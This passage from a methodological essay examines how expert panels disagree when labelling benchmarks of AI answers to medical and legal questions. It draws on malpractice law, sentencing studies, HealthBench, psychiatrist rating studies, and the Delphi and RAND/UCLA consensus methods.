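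The tests also exist to settle liability. A finding of negligence can damage a doctor's finances and reputation, which is a good reason to protect minority opinions. Reading a question such as "Did your cardiologist tell you to stop for three days?" takes a user little effort. An assistant may therefore be right to ask about a plan that would pass the Bolam test, and a panel that used the test to decide when assistants should speak up would probably have them do so too rarely.

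Finally, each side in a lawsuit looks for expert witnesses who support it, so the five-to-three split in Bolitho is poor evidence of how pediatricians in general would have divided. Panel organizers can get better evidence by recruiting experts before finding out what they think of the cases.

### Deciding without unanimity

Courts can decide a case even when experts disagree, and one way they do this is by applying the burden of proof. In a civil case, the person suing usually has to show that her claim is more likely than not to be true, and she loses if the evidence is evenly balanced. The headnote to *Bolitho v City & Hackney HA* (Medical Law Reports, 1998) records that the family had to prove what the absent doctor would probably have done.

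A verdict for the doctor therefore doesn't establish that the treatment was right. If a panel requires proof before it records "user mistaken", the alternative label should be "not shown to be mistaken". The label "user correct" would treat a lack of proof that the user was wrong as proof that the user was right, and an assistant that had sensibly questioned the user's plan might lose marks for it.

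The organizers must also decide how much proof to require. An expert who is 70% sure that the apixaban plan is unsound would vote "mistaken" under the civil standard but not under the criminal one, which requires proof beyond reasonable doubt. If the form doesn't specify a standard, two experts with the same opinion of the plan may give different labels.

Another method is to record dissent. Appeal judges decide by majority, but those who disagree can publish their reasons. In *Sidaway*, a 1985 case about warning patients of risks, most of the judges relied on the Bolam test. Lord Scarman argued instead for a test centred on the patient, and thirty years later the UK Supreme Court largely adopted his position in *Montgomery*. A dataset can preserve minority opinions in the same way by storing each expert's label and reasons beside the adjudicated label. If SDCEP later revised its advice on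 apixaban, the maintainers could see which labels had depended on the old version.

Judges can also hear experts together, a practice called concurrent expert evidence that Australian courts pioneered. The experts usually meet beforehand and write down where they agree, where they disagree and why. They then testify side by side, answering the judge's questions and commenting on one another's answers. The judge still decides, so the experts don't have to reach a consensus.

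At the trial in Montgomery, one of Montgomery's experts said that failing to mention the risk was contrary to proper practice. The health board's lawyer then asked him about an imaginary conversation in which the obstetrician mentioned "risks" in general terms and recommended trying a vaginal birth. He said he could go along with that if the doctor then asked whether the patient was happy with the decision. The trial judge cited this answer in ruling against Montgomery. If all four experts had responded to the same imaginary conversation, it would have been easier to tell whether they disagreed about the duty to warn or were picturing different facts.

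A written list of agreed points would help a panel for the same reason. Dentists who gave the apixaban plan different labels might find that they all consider three days too long for a simple extraction and differ only on whether to assume a cardiologist ordered it.

### How often reviewers and judges agree

Experts who review malpractice claims agree about as poorly as doctors who review hospital care. In *Variation in Expert Opinion in Medical Malpractice Review*, Posner, Caplan and Cheney (1996) had two anesthesiologists independently assess each of 103 claims. In 62% of claims, the two reviewers agreed on whether the care was appropriate, with a kappa of 0.37.

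Judges disagree on identical files too. In *The Second Circuit Sentencing Study* (Partridge and Eldridge, 1974), 50 federal judges in New York, Connecticut and Vermont each sentenced about 30 defendants on paper, using presentence reports that described the offense and the defendant's background. Twenty of the reports came from real cases, chosen to resemble the courts' ordinary work, with the identifying details changed.

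In 16 of those 20 cases, the judges disagreed on whether the defendant should go to prison at all. They still disagreed in 12 cases when the five harshest and five most lenient sentences in each were excluded. In one post office embezzlement case, at least half of the 48 judges chose prison and at least a quarter did not. A majority label of "prison" would not show that split. In the first case on the list, an extortion case, sentences ranged from three years to twenty years plus a $65,000 fine.

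Almost all the judges were relatively severe in some cases and relatively mild in others, and the researchers found no pattern that explained it. Correcting each judge's scores for general harshness would therefore have removed little of the disagreement. If the same is true of a panel, its organizers can't solve the problem by adjusting a strict dentist's ratings.

The judges knew nobody would serve these sentences, so they may have taken less care than in court. Partridge and Eldridge thought this probably exaggerated the disagreement, but not by much, because experienced judges varied just as widely on familiar kinds of offense. Using identical reports probably reduced the disagreement, because in real cases probation officers describe similar defendants differently. The researchers also left out responses from judges who said they needed more information, so the published ranges don't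 show how often that happened. Federal sentencing guidelines later narrowed the differences between judges, so these figures describe an older system that gave them more discretion.

Studies of asylum decisions compare judges who heard different cases. One covered about 140,000 decisions by 225 US immigration judges. In Miami, Colombian applicants had a 5% chance of success before one judge and an 88% chance before another in the same building. Such a comparison can be informative, according to TRAC, a research group that analyzes US government records, because judges should receive roughly the same mix of strong and weak claims if their court assigns cases at random and each judge hears enough of them. The comparison doesn't work across courts, because a judge's grant rate depends heavily on who comes before the court. TRAC's *Asylum Success Varies Widely Among Immigration Judges* reports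 that Chinese applicants succeed in more than 65% of cases and Mexican applicants in only 15%.

Even with random assignment, the gap between two judges' grant rates shows only the minimum share of cases on which they would disagree. For the two Miami judges, that minimum is 83%. But two judges who each grant half of their cases might agree on every case or on none. The sentencing experiment suggests that this hidden disagreement can be large, since judges whose severity varies from case to case may have similar averages. Organizers who give each expert a different batch of cases can't measure this disagreement either, so at least some cases should go to every expert.

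### Lawyers grading AI answers

Lawyers have recently begun to grade AI systems' answers for benchmarks, but nobody in these studies asks them whether a user was mistaken.

Drozdov, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Legal Research Bench*, tested AI agents on 413 questions about US law. To check the language model that scored the answers, three attorneys graded 45 responses against 341 yes-or-no criteria, such as whether a response stated a particular rule. Agreement among the attorneys was 83.4%, with a kappa of 0.644. The paper describes the 83.4% both as agreement between pairs of attorneys and as agreement with the majority. If it refers to pairs, all three attorneys agreed on about 75% of the criteria. If it refers to the majority, they all agreed on only about 50%, because each attorney's own vote counts toward the majority.

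The figure comes from fairly favorable conditions. The team kept only questions whose answers were objective enough for attorneys to agree on, which by design excludes most disputed cases. Each criterion was also much narrower than "Was this a good answer?"

Agreement was lower when experts gave answers an overall score. *LEXam* (2025), a benchmark built from law exams, had three legal experts independently score 50 question-and-answer pairs from 0 to 10. Their scores had an average correlation of 0.70 but a weighted kappa of only 0.49, and differed by about two points on average. If one expert is generally harsher than another, that lowers this kind of kappa but not the correlation. Experts also disagree when scoring answers written by people. Nagl cites a 1968 study in which 17 US law professors graded the same student essays without a scoring guide. The reliability of a single professor's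 grade was 0.58, compared with 0.96 for the average of all 17.

Detailed criteria seem to help experts agree. In *Evaluating Legal Reasoning Traces with Legal Issue Tree Rubrics* (2025), two lawyers who checked legal reasoning issue by issue reached a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.87. Such criteria don't remove differences in strictness, though, and a few unusual graders can have a large effect on agreement. In *AIReg-Bench* (2025), groups of three legal experts judged whether technical documents complied with AI regulation, with an alpha of 0.651. Removing two experts whose biases ran in opposite directions raised it to 0.786. Removing experts can help diagnose a problem, but organizers who drop them until agreement improves may be discarding a legitimate minority view.

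Agreement can also be a misleading goal. *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to write legal work at three intended levels of quality, then had practicing attorneys assess it. When the attorneys scored each piece against a rubric, the resulting order had an average rank correlation of 0.150 with the intended one. When they chose the better of two pieces, the correlation was 0.908, and the work took less than half the time. Individual choices matched the intended order only 66.9% of the time, so the high correlation came from combining many of them. These correlations also reflect the attorneys' accuracy only if the versions meant to be better really were better. And comparing two plans for taking apixaban would show a panel which is safer, but not whether either is acceptable.

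## Why experts disagree about an assistant's answer

Most recent studies in medicine and law ask experts to judge an AI assistant's answer, not the user's plan. In the apixaban case, two experts might disagree about whether it was acceptable for the assistant to write the reminders and add a line about checking with the prescriber. The organizers need to know why the experts disagree before they can respond sensibly.

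### Four sources of disagreement

Experts may disagree because one of them overlooked something and would change the label as soon as a colleague pointed it out. The case may omit facts about the user, so experts make different guesses about them. Experts who agree on all the facts may still hold different professional standards. Or the evidence may not yet show which course is better for patients.

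| Source | How it could split experts on the apixaban answer | What would resolve it |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | One expert reads "three days" as "three doses" | Pointing to the words and asking again |
| Missing facts about the user | One assumes that a cardiologist ordered the stop, the other that the man decided on it himself | Adding the fact, or writing a version of the case for each possibility |
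| Different professional standards | Both consider the plan dangerous, but only one thinks a line about the prescriber is enough | A written standard chosen by the organizers, or a separate label for each standard |
| Unsettled evidence | If he planned to skip only one dose, they might disagree about whether that does more good than harm | Better research, and until then a label that leaves the question open |

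The three-day plan fits only the first three rows well, because hardly anyone defends such a plan. Unsettled evidence would be a likely explanation for the experts' disagreement only if the plan were more moderate.

Disagreements caused by missing facts are hard to separate from disagreements about standards. Telling the panel that a cardiologist ordered the stop would probably settle whether the plan was sound. The experts could still disagree about the assistant's answer, because the assistant didn't know about the order when it replied, and what it should do without an important fact depends on their standards.

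*Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026) tested AI systems on health questions that broke off early or lacked a necessary clinical detail. One clinician's scores for appropriate uncertainty averaged 0.52, and another's averaged 0.70. The suggested explanation is that the clinicians preferred different policies, both defensible. One policy is to ask for clarification before advising, and the other is to give conditional safety advice straight away and admit the uncertainty. One clinician may also simply have been a harsher marker, and two averages aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

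In *OpenMTB-Audit* (2026), a test of AI systems that advise on cancer treatment, two oncologists separately labeled 50 cases and agreed on 34, with a kappa of 0.553. Of the 16 disagreements, 15 concerned whether the case contained enough information or whether the treatment was the best choice. Seven resulted from missing clinical information. One oncologist applied the benchmark's definitions strictly and matched its labels on all 50 cases, while the other may have relied partly on preferred clinical practice. More information might have settled those seven cases, but so might a clearer instruction about whether to follow the definitions or clinical practice.

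*When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues, 2026) uses a coarser division, separating disagreements that signal an error from those in which each side has a defensible view. Its example is an AI-written note about a patient with chest pain. Whether the note kept the instruction to seek emergency care is a question of fact, so adjudication should settle any disagreement about it. Clinicians can reasonably differ on whether the note is complete enough, and the paper recommends keeping that disagreement on record. This division works for disagreements caused by oversights or differing standards, but those caused by missing facts fit neither group. Two experts who guess differently about the cardiologist may both be reasonable, yet one extra sentence in the case could end their disagreement about the plan.

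Organizers can learn a lot by asking each expert to give a written reason for their label and name any fact that would change it. An expert who writes "fine if his cardiologist told him to" has identified a missing fact. One who writes "he'll ignore that last line" is predicting how users will behave, which a study could test.

### Oversights and differences in wording

*Agentic clinical reasoning over longitudinal myeloma records* (Moll, Lübberstedt and colleagues, 2026) gives some idea of how many disagreements turn out to be minor. In the study, oncologists answered 500 questions about patients with multiple myeloma, a blood cancer. A typical question was whether a patient was currently taking a particular drug or qualified for a certain treatment. The oncologists were reading medical records, not judging an assistant's answers, although their answers later became the reference labels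 for testing AI systems.

Two of the four oncologists worked separately on each question, and they agreed on 326 questions. The team dropped 31, nearly all because neither oncologist found a clear answer in the record. A senior hematologist settled the other 143.

| What the adjudicator found | Questions | Share of the 143 |
|---|---|---|
| The same answer in different words | 56 | 39.2% |
| An error or omission that wouldn't change a clinical decision | 52 | 36.4% |
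| Different conclusions with different consequences for treatment | 12 | 8.4% |
| An unclear question or record | 10 | 7.0% |
| An answer from only one oncologist | 8 | 5.6% |
| The same answer in more or less detail | 5 | 3.5% |

In 61 of the 143 cases, the oncologists hadn't really disagreed. Fixed answer options would prevent many such mismatches, though they would work less well for questions that call for a list of drugs and dates. Only 12 differences were clinically significant, which is 2.4% of the original 500 questions.

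Expert disagreement would probably be harder to resolve in a pushback evaluation than these figures suggest. Most of the questions had an answer somewhere in the record, which left little room for different standards. Agreement fell from a kappa of 0.69 when the answer was in a single document to 0.57 on harder questions, where the oncologists had to apply several criteria to evidence from different documents. The categories also mix causes with consequences, so the counts don't show whether a clinically significant difference came from a careless reading or a real difference of judgment.

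One person did all the adjudication and had also drafted the questions. When Moll and colleagues tested their main AI system, its answers differed from the reference labels on 115 questions. The hematologist reviewed these and decided that the system was right and the label wrong in 11 of them. The labels that the system matched may also include errors, because nobody reviewed them in the same way.

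### Missing information in HealthBench

HealthBench, OpenAI's benchmark for AI answers to health questions, includes physicians' judgments on whether an answer met a particular criterion, such as one about hedging or emergency referrals. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analyzes 60,896 of these judgments by 186 physicians. It counts each pairing of an answer with a criterion as one case, and the physicians disagreed on 22.5% of the 29,511 cases.

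The physicians agreed on 77.5% of cases, but they would often have agreed by chance because they marked the criterion as met in 77.0% of their judgments. With two graders per case, chance agreement would be about 65% and kappa about 0.36.

Borgohain and Mariathas also divided the variance in the labels by source. The criterion accounted for 15.8% and the physician's general strictness or leniency for 2.4%. They attribute the remaining 81.8% to two kinds of noise in judgment. Pattern noise is a particular doctor's reaction to a particular case, and occasion noise is the same doctor's inconsistency from day to day.

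This probably overstates the noise because the model includes the criterion and the physician but not the answer, so it can't separate disagreement about one answer from real differences between good and bad answers. The split rate allows a rough correction. Two opposite yes-or-no labels have a variance of 0.5, so a 22.5% split rate implies an average variance of about 0.11 within cases, out of a total of 0.18. After subtracting the variance due to physicians' general leniency, disagreement makes up about 60% of the total. The other 22 percentage points of the variance the model leaves unexplained reflect differences between answers, which any useful benchmark should have.

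Much of the disagreement is still unexplained, and most of the obvious explanations failed. The criterion accounted for only 3.6% to 6.9% of the variation in whether physicians disagreed, depending on the method. No medical specialty clearly differed from another. Removing the votes of seven unusually strict or lenient physicians reduced the split rate by only 0.06 percentage points.

Missing information did make a difference. In a separate process, physicians had tagged some of the users' questions by the kind of uncertainty they involved. Borgohain and Mariathas compared the split rates:

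| Uncertainty in the user's question | Cases | Physicians split on the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Missing context or ambiguous wording | 3,420 | 28.0% |
| Genuine medical uncertainty only | 2,376 | 13.4% |
| Neither | 2,730 | 13.2% |

Unsettled evidence may still divide experts who are judging users' plans. HealthBench provides little information about how often this would happen, because its physicians were judging whether answers met a criterion. Two doctors who would treat a patient differently can both approve of an answer that explains why the choice is difficult. For example, dentists who disagree about skipping one dose of apixaban might well agree that an assistant should mention both bleeding and clots, but they would disagree again if a panel asked them whether skipping the dose was a mistake.

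The tags explain only about 3% of the variation in whether physicians split, because most cases were unanimous even when information was missing. The tag is therefore a poor guide to any single case. Missing information may still matter in practice, since the cases with this problem account for about 960 of the roughly 1,640 splits in this comparison. If writing these cases better lowered their split rate to that of the others, about 500 splits would disappear, or three in ten of the total.

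That estimate assumes that the missing information caused the extra disagreement, but the comparison doesn't adjust for the criteria, some of which may be harder to apply. The cases about seeking context had the highest split rate of the seven groups in HealthBench, at 30.0%. Physicians might find it hard to judge whether an assistant asked enough questions, even when the case is well written. In a stricter test, one set of physicians would see the original question, another set would see the same question with the missing fact included, and both would apply the same criterion.

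Another limitation is that 94.1% of the cases had exactly two graders. When two physicians disagree, almost all their colleagues might side with one of them, or the profession might be evenly divided. An organizer would want to treat these situations differently, but can't distinguish them with this data. No physician graded the same case twice either, so nobody knows how much of the disagreement came from individual physicians being inconsistent. Borgohain and Mariathas think it could be 20% to 40% of the unexplained variance, but they base this on the study in which pathologists reread breast biopsies.

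### Three psychiatrists with different standards

In HealthBench, physicians seemed to differ little in general strictness. Individual differences were much more visible in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI Safety Testing* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026). Three psychiatrists used five-point scales to rate 360 AI answers to invented messages about mental health on eight qualities, including correctness, empathy and potential harm. Before starting, they spent 90 minutes reviewing the scales and discussing practice ratings.

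The psychiatrists still agreed poorly. The intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) for a single psychiatrist ranged from 0.087 to 0.295, depending on the quality being rated. The team also measured how far the ratings of each answer lay from their average. Disagreement was greatest for answers that risked reinforcing hallucinations (0.602 points), supporting suicidal thoughts (0.598), supporting self-harm (0.566) or going along with delusions (0.564). It was lowest for answers about ADHD (0.461). That gap is only about 0.14 points, so the psychiatrists disagreed substantially on every subject and somewhat more on the most dangerous ones.

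When the researchers interviewed them afterwards, the three experts described different priorities. Expert A asked first whether an answer could hurt someone. Expert B cared most about whether an answer would encourage the person to seek help, and worried that a safe but cold answer would make people close the chat. Expert C emphasized the user's culture and circumstances.

The experts disagreed most clearly about how well the answers explained the limits of an AI system. Expert C gave high marks only when an answer explicitly reminded the user that it came from an AI and not a professional. Expert A was satisfied if an answer didn't claim to be therapy and suggested professional help. On this quality, A's ratings averaged 3.82, B's 3.54 and C's 2.13. C gave a 2 to 332 of the 360 answers. Neither rereading the answers nor learning more about the users would have changed C's mind, because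 C thought an assistant should give the reminder precisely when it knows so little about the person.

Krippendorff's alpha for this quality was −0.203, so the psychiatrists agreed less than chance would predict. A constant difference in strictness between them is enough to explain this. Two ratings of the same answer always came from different psychiatrists, whereas some of the random pairs that alpha uses to estimate chance came from the same psychiatrist and so tended to be closer. Jafari and colleagues instead take the negative alpha to mean that when one psychiatrist scored an answer high, the others systematically scored it low. They also point out that when psychiatrist A gave an answer a 4, psychiatrist C gave it a 2 in 96% of cases. But C gave a 2 to 92% of all the answers, so this is weak evidence that C objected particularly to the answers A liked.

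The paper is inconsistent about the direction of the harm scales. In the scoring guide, 5 means no foreseeable harm, and 1 on the severity scale means death or irreversible harm is likely. The psychiatrists saw these descriptions next to every answer. But when Jafari and colleagues discuss the results, they treat higher scores as meaning more harm, and conclude that C, whose ratings averaged 4.73 for severity and 4.78 for likelihood, considered the answers the most dangerous.

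The scoring guide's direction, in which 5 means no harm, is much more plausible. The other two psychiatrists' averages were between 3.94 and 4.33, so if higher scores meant more harm, all three would have considered the typical answer very dangerous, even for questions about ADHD. If the guide is right, C rated the answers safest of the three psychiatrists, but worst on empathy and on explaining the AI's limits. B saw the most potential harm, although the interviews describe A as the one who put safety first. C's safety ratings would then weaken the claim that C had a uniformly severe outlook. The direction of the scales doesn't affect the agreement statistics, provided that all three psychiatrists read them the same way.

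The interviews are good evidence that the psychiatrists applied different standards, at least on the AI's limits, where psychiatrist C's explanation closely matches the ratings. They are weaker evidence for three distinct schools of thought, because only one psychiatrist held each outlook, and the differences could be individual. People asked to explain 360 ratings afterwards may also describe their reasoning as tidier than it was.

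### Why individual experts mattered more in one study

The two studies conflict less than they seem to. The HealthBench physicians only had to say whether an answer met a criterion that someone else had written. The psychiatrists also had a scoring guide, but its categories were broad enough for each of them to decide what mattered most. A yes-or-no form also hides differences in degree, since two experts who would rate an answer 3 and 5 may both mark it "met".

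The figure of 2.4% covers only general leniency. A psychiatrist like C, who was strict about the AI's limits and lenient about harm, might look average on it. Borgohain and Mariathas briefly report a model that also allowed for physicians treating particular criteria differently. These differences accounted for about half of the variance previously attributed to the criterion, which would be roughly 8% of the total. Individual physicians would then account for about 10%, still a modest share.

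With only three psychiatrists, one unusual person can also dominate the results. If the team had recruited someone with views closer to A's in place of C, the study might have reported much better agreement on the AI's limits. HealthBench's 186 physicians give a better idea of how much doctors' opinions vary, though those opinions are harder to interpret because nobody interviewed the physicians.

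The subject may also matter, since the profession hasn't settled what an AI should do for someone in distress. But subject alone can't explain the psychiatrists' poor agreement. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, Bentley, Belli and colleagues had six clinicians rate simulated conversations between chatbots and users, most of whom had some risk of suicide. Three clinicians rated each of the 90 conversations on five aspects of safety, and they were unanimous 74.7% of the time. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.77, compared with 0.209 at best among the psychiatrists, though the comparison is rough because the scales differed.

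These clinicians had a form with 30 specific items, and training and feedback after each batch of 30 conversations. The form also settled the issue that divided A and C. If a chatbot failed to remind the user that it was an AI, the clinicians were to count this as "suboptimal" with a low potential for harm. They could apply that rule consistently without agreeing with it. An alpha of 0.77 shows that a detailed standard can produce consistent labels, but not that other clinicians would choose the same standard.

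The six clinicians may also have agreed more because they all worked for Spring Health, the company that employed the researchers. Some of the agreement was automatic, because a clinician who found no sign of suicide risk had to mark the other four aspects "not relevant".

Experts given the same guidelines can still disagree. Abou Mrad and colleagues cite an audit of 124 urology consultations in which three urologists used the same guidelines and read the same transcripts but reached only slight to fair agreement on which of an AI auditor's warnings were meaningful. Presumably the guidelines covered how to treat patients but not how serious a lapse had to be to merit a warning. A panel judging the apixaban answer could disagree for the same reason if the organizers supplied the SDCEP guidance and nothing about what an assistant owes its users.

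OpenAI's figure is hard to place between the psychiatrists' poor agreement and the better result at Spring Health. *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (OpenAI, October 2025) reports that psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed more than 1,800 AI answers involving serious mental health situations. They agreed 71% to 77% of the time on whether an answer was desirable, which the company calls fair reliability.

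This is raw agreement, and OpenAI doesn't report how many answers the clinicians found desirable. If each clinician found half of them desirable, the range corresponds to a kappa of 0.42 to 0.54, which is moderate agreement. If each put 80% of the answers in the same category, it corresponds to a kappa of 0.09 to 0.28, which is hardly better than chance.

### What averaging can and can't fix

Organizers often respond to disagreement by adding experts and averaging their ratings. The Spearman-Brown formula predicts how much this will help:

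reliability of the average = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Here r is the reliability of one expert and k is the number of experts. The earlier estimates for reviews of hospital deaths come from the same formula.

Averaging ratings reduces noise without reducing the real differences between answers. Across all eight qualities, the psychiatrists' ratings had an ICC of 0.269, so real differences accounted for 26.9% of the variance and everything else for 73.1%. Averaging three psychiatrists' ratings divides the 73.1 by three, leaving 24.4. The reliability of the average is 26.9 / (26.9 + 24.4), or about 0.525, as Jafari and colleagues report. Reaching 0.80 would require about eleven psychiatrists.

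| Quality | ICC for one psychiatrist | ICC for the average of three | Psychiatrists needed for 0.80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explaining the AI's limits | 0.087 | 0.223 | 42 |
| Severity of potential harm | 0.186 | 0.406 | 18 |
| Active listening | 0.295 | 0.556 | 10 |
| All eight qualities together | 0.269 | 0.525 | 11 |

These numbers assume that additional experts would resemble the original three and make independent errors. The figures in the last column are rough because they are based on only three psychiatrists. A study of a different subject could need far fewer experts.

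Averaging experts' ratings reduces the effect of oversights, since different people tend to overlook different things. It is less useful when the case description leaves out facts. If 60% of a large panel assumes that the man on apixaban is following his cardiologist's orders, the average rating mainly reflects how common that assumption is. Asking more experts would make the average more stable, but adding a sentence about the cardiologist to the description would be easier and more informative.

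Averaging can mislead when experts hold different standards. Suppose psychiatrist A gives an answer a 4 for explaining the AI's limits and psychiatrist C gives it a 2. The average is 3, which the scoring guide defines as a partial disclaimer in an answer that is still slightly too directive, but neither psychiatrist thought that. Forty-two psychiatrists might produce a very reliable average, but it would still depend on how many people like A and how many like C the organizers recruited.

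## Anonymous rounds: the Delphi method and RAND/UCLA ratings

Averaging experts' first ratings gives them no chance to correct mistakes. If the organizers show the experts one another's answers and ask them to rate the case again, someone who overlooked a detail can correct their rating. But experts may also change a rating just because they are outnumbered or because a more senior colleague disagrees. The Delphi method is meant to allow corrections while reducing this pressure. RAND, an American research organization, developed the method in the late 1940s and early 1950s, and its early uses included forecasts of military and technological developments.

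### How the rounds work

Suppose the organizers want a label for the milder apixaban case, in which the man skips only the morning dose before one simple extraction. They first choose a panel. Rowe and Wright (2001), in *Expert Opinions in Forecasting*, recommend 5 to 20 experts with different kinds of knowledge, so this panel might include dentists, cardiologists and a pharmacist.

Each member rates the plan alone, say from 1 (clearly unsound) to 9 (clearly sound), and gives a reason. The classic version of the method starts with an open round in which members propose the issues to rate. Most researchers skip this round to save time, but it could be worth keeping for a pushback evaluation because it might show that some members are thinking about the man's belief and others about his plan.

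The organizers then send everyone a summary of the ratings, usually the median and the quartiles (the points that cut off the lowest and highest quarters), along with the members' reasons but not their names. A member might learn that one colleague relied on the Scottish guidance and another on the FDA's text, which differ on this dose. In the classic version, only members whose ratings fall outside the quartiles have to explain their ratings. Rowe and Wright tentatively suggest asking everyone, because people can give the same rating for different reasons.

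The members rate the plan again, and the cycle repeats until the organizers' stopping rule is met. The panel's answer is the median or mean of the last ratings.

Anonymity removes some of the social pressure on panel members. A young dentist can't defer to a famous cardiologist if he doesn't know which opinion is hers, and a member can change her mind without losing face. The summary also gives every member's rating the same weight, whereas in an ordinary meeting the most talkative people may have the most influence. But members can still see the majority view from the median.

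### Consensus and stability

A panel reaches consensus when enough of its members agree, and stability when their answers stop changing between rounds. Suppose nine experts vote on whether the man is mistaken, and the organizers require seven votes on one side for consensus. If the panel splits five to four in the second round and again in the third, with the same people on each side, it is stable but has no consensus. If the vote moves from five to four to seven to two, the panel has reached consensus but may not be stable, and another round could bring the vote to nine to zero or back to five to four.

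Rowe and Wright recommend stopping once answers are stable, and warn against adding rounds to force a consensus among experts who have good reasons to differ. Three rounds are usually enough. In one experiment they cite, accuracy improved up to the third round and then fell, while in another, quality improved up to the fourth and then leveled off. Members also tend to drop out between rounds. If a panel splits six to three and the three dissenters stop replying, the next round will be unanimous even though nobody has changed their mind.

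Organizers who use a consensus threshold have to choose it before they see the votes. Suppose the profession is evenly divided on the skipped dose, so that each of nine randomly chosen experts is equally likely to vote either way. A panel will still sometimes reach a "consensus" by luck:

| Votes required on one side | Chance of a false consensus |
|---|---|
| 5 of 9 | 100% |
| 6 of 9 | 51% |
| 7 of 9 | 18% |
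| 8 of 9 | 4% |
| 9 of 9 | 0.4% |

With a threshold of seven, the organizers would report a consensus on nearly one in five of these evenly divided cases. If they set the threshold after seeing the votes, they could report a worthless consensus on every case, because nine votes can't split evenly and one side always has at least five.

Published Delphi studies are often vague about what they count as consensus. *Defining consensus* (Diamond, Grant and colleagues, 2014) reviewed a random sample of 100 studies from 2000 to 2009. 98 claimed to assess consensus, but only 72 defined it. A published definition doesn't prove that the researchers chose it in advance, so the share of studies with sound thresholds could be even lower.

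### Whether Delphi makes answers more accurate

Rowe and Wright counted the experiments that compared Delphi groups with simpler arrangements. Delphi groups were more accurate than the simple average of separate individuals' answers in 12 studies and less accurate in two, with two ties. They were more accurate than ordinary group meetings in five studies and less accurate in one, with one tie. Rowe and Wright's earlier review, *The Delphi Technique as a Forecasting Tool* (1999), counted two ties with ordinary meetings and found no consistent advantage for Delphi over other structured methods.

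They describe the advantage over meetings as substantial and the advantage over averaging as smaller, but the tally is stronger evidence for the advantage over averaging. If two methods were equally good and each study were a coin toss, a split at least as lopsided as the 12 to 2 against averaging would occur about 1% of the time. A split at least as lopsided as the 5 to 1 against meetings would occur about 22% of the time, so it could easily be luck.

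The tally doesn't show how much accuracy improved. The experiments also used different, usually simplified, versions of Delphi, and many asked students almanac questions, such as what the diameter of Jupiter is. Students who know nothing about a topic have little reason to keep their first guess, so experts may well respond differently to the same feedback.

A more serious limitation is that researchers can measure accuracy only when a question has an answer they can check. They can't check, for example, whether skipping one dose of apixaban falls below professional standards. The experiments give some support for using Delphi on the factual parts of a case, such as how much a missed dose raises the risk of a clot, but they are much weaker evidence that several rounds will improve a judgment about standards.

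Expertise also seems to affect whether the rounds improve accuracy. In a 1971 experiment that Rowe and Wright describe, panels of computing staff and naval personnel became more accurate over the rounds on questions in their own fields, but less accurate on other questions. This is a problem for a mixed panel, since every member will be outside their field for part of the case. A dentist who knows little about strokes may move toward the median on that point because she has no better basis for an answer.

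### Do members simply conform?

Delphi ratings generally move closer together from round to round. Members may be learning from one another or just following the majority, and convergence alone doesn't show which.

Some experiments support the suspicion that panel members conform. Control groups that reconsidered their answers without any feedback did as well as the Delphi groups or better. In most such studies, however, the feedback was only a mean or median. Members could see that others disagreed with them but not why, so they had little to learn from it.

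Rowe and Wright tested how seeing other members' reasons affects forecasts in a 1996 experiment. Some participants revised their forecasts without feedback, others saw the group's means and medians, and others saw members' reasons but no averages. Accuracy improved most among those who saw reasons. They were less inclined than the others to change their forecasts, but when they did, they tended to move toward the right answer. The other participants made larger changes, which didn't generally make their forecasts more accurate.

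This is a good reply to the claim that feedback works only through conformity, but it doesn't answer every objection to Delphi. The participants who received no feedback also changed their forecasts more than those who saw reasons, and they had no majority to follow. So some of the change between rounds is probably inconsistency, as when pathologists disagreed with their own earlier diagnoses. The experiment also didn't test sending the median together with the reasons, which is what organizers usually do. A 1974 study offers some evidence that the combination works better than the median alone, but members might still follow the median.

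Panel organizers can look for conformity by asking anyone who changes a rating why they did so. A good explanation refers to the case itself, such as "I hadn't noticed that it was a simple extraction," rather than to the other ratings, such as "everyone else gave it a 3."

### Ratings that can end in "uncertain"

In the mid-1980s, researchers at RAND and the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) adapted Delphi for medicine. They wanted to know how often patients had procedures they didn't need or went without ones they did. Trials rarely covered every kind of patient, so the researchers asked panels to judge which procedures were appropriate for which patients.

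*The RAND/UCLA Appropriateness Method User's Manual* (Fitch, Bernstein and colleagues, 2001) explains how such a panel works. Each member receives a review of the evidence and a list of imaginary patients, which can run to hundreds or even thousands. The member then rates the procedure for each patient from 1 (the expected harms greatly outweigh the benefits) to 9 (the expected benefits greatly outweigh the harms). Members ignore cost. They also assume an average patient, doctor and hospital, so that a surgeon doesn't reject an operation because his own hospital does it badly.

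RAND/UCLA panel members first rate the cases at home. They then meet for a day or two with a moderator, and each receives a form showing their own ratings and the spread of the panel's. After discussing the cases, they rate them again individually. The method is less anonymous than Delphi so that members can question one another. Nobody presses them to agree, because the aim is to separate real clinical disagreement from disagreement caused by fatigue or misunderstanding.

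The panel can also rewrite a case at the meeting. In one example, members viewed heart patients with a negative stress test differently from those with an inconclusive one, so they split the category in two.

The second ratings determine the classification. The last column below shows how organizers could adapt it to a user's plan:

| Second ratings | RAND/UCLA classification | Possible label |
|---|---|---|
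| Median of 7–9, without disagreement | Appropriate | User not mistaken |
| Median of 4–6, or any median with disagreement | Uncertain | Uncertain |
| Median of 1–3, without disagreement | Inappropriate | User mistaken |

In the RAND/UCLA method, "disagreement" on a nine-member panel formally means that at least three members rate a case 1–3 and at least three rate it 7–9, so three dissenting members can be enough to make a case "uncertain", whatever the median. Panels of 11 to 13 need four members at each end, and panels of 14 to 16 need five. RAND's researchers had tried other definitions, including one under which a single 1 and a single 9 counted as disagreement.

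These cutoffs can ignore a wide spread of ratings that just misses one of the boundaries. Fitch and colleagues describe a newer measure that fits any panel size. It takes the gap between the 30th and 70th percentiles of the ratings and compares it with a limit:

limit = 2.35 + 1.5 × (distance from the middle of the gap to 5)

If the gap is wider than the limit, the panel disagrees. The limit is lowest when the ratings are balanced around 5, the middle of the scale.

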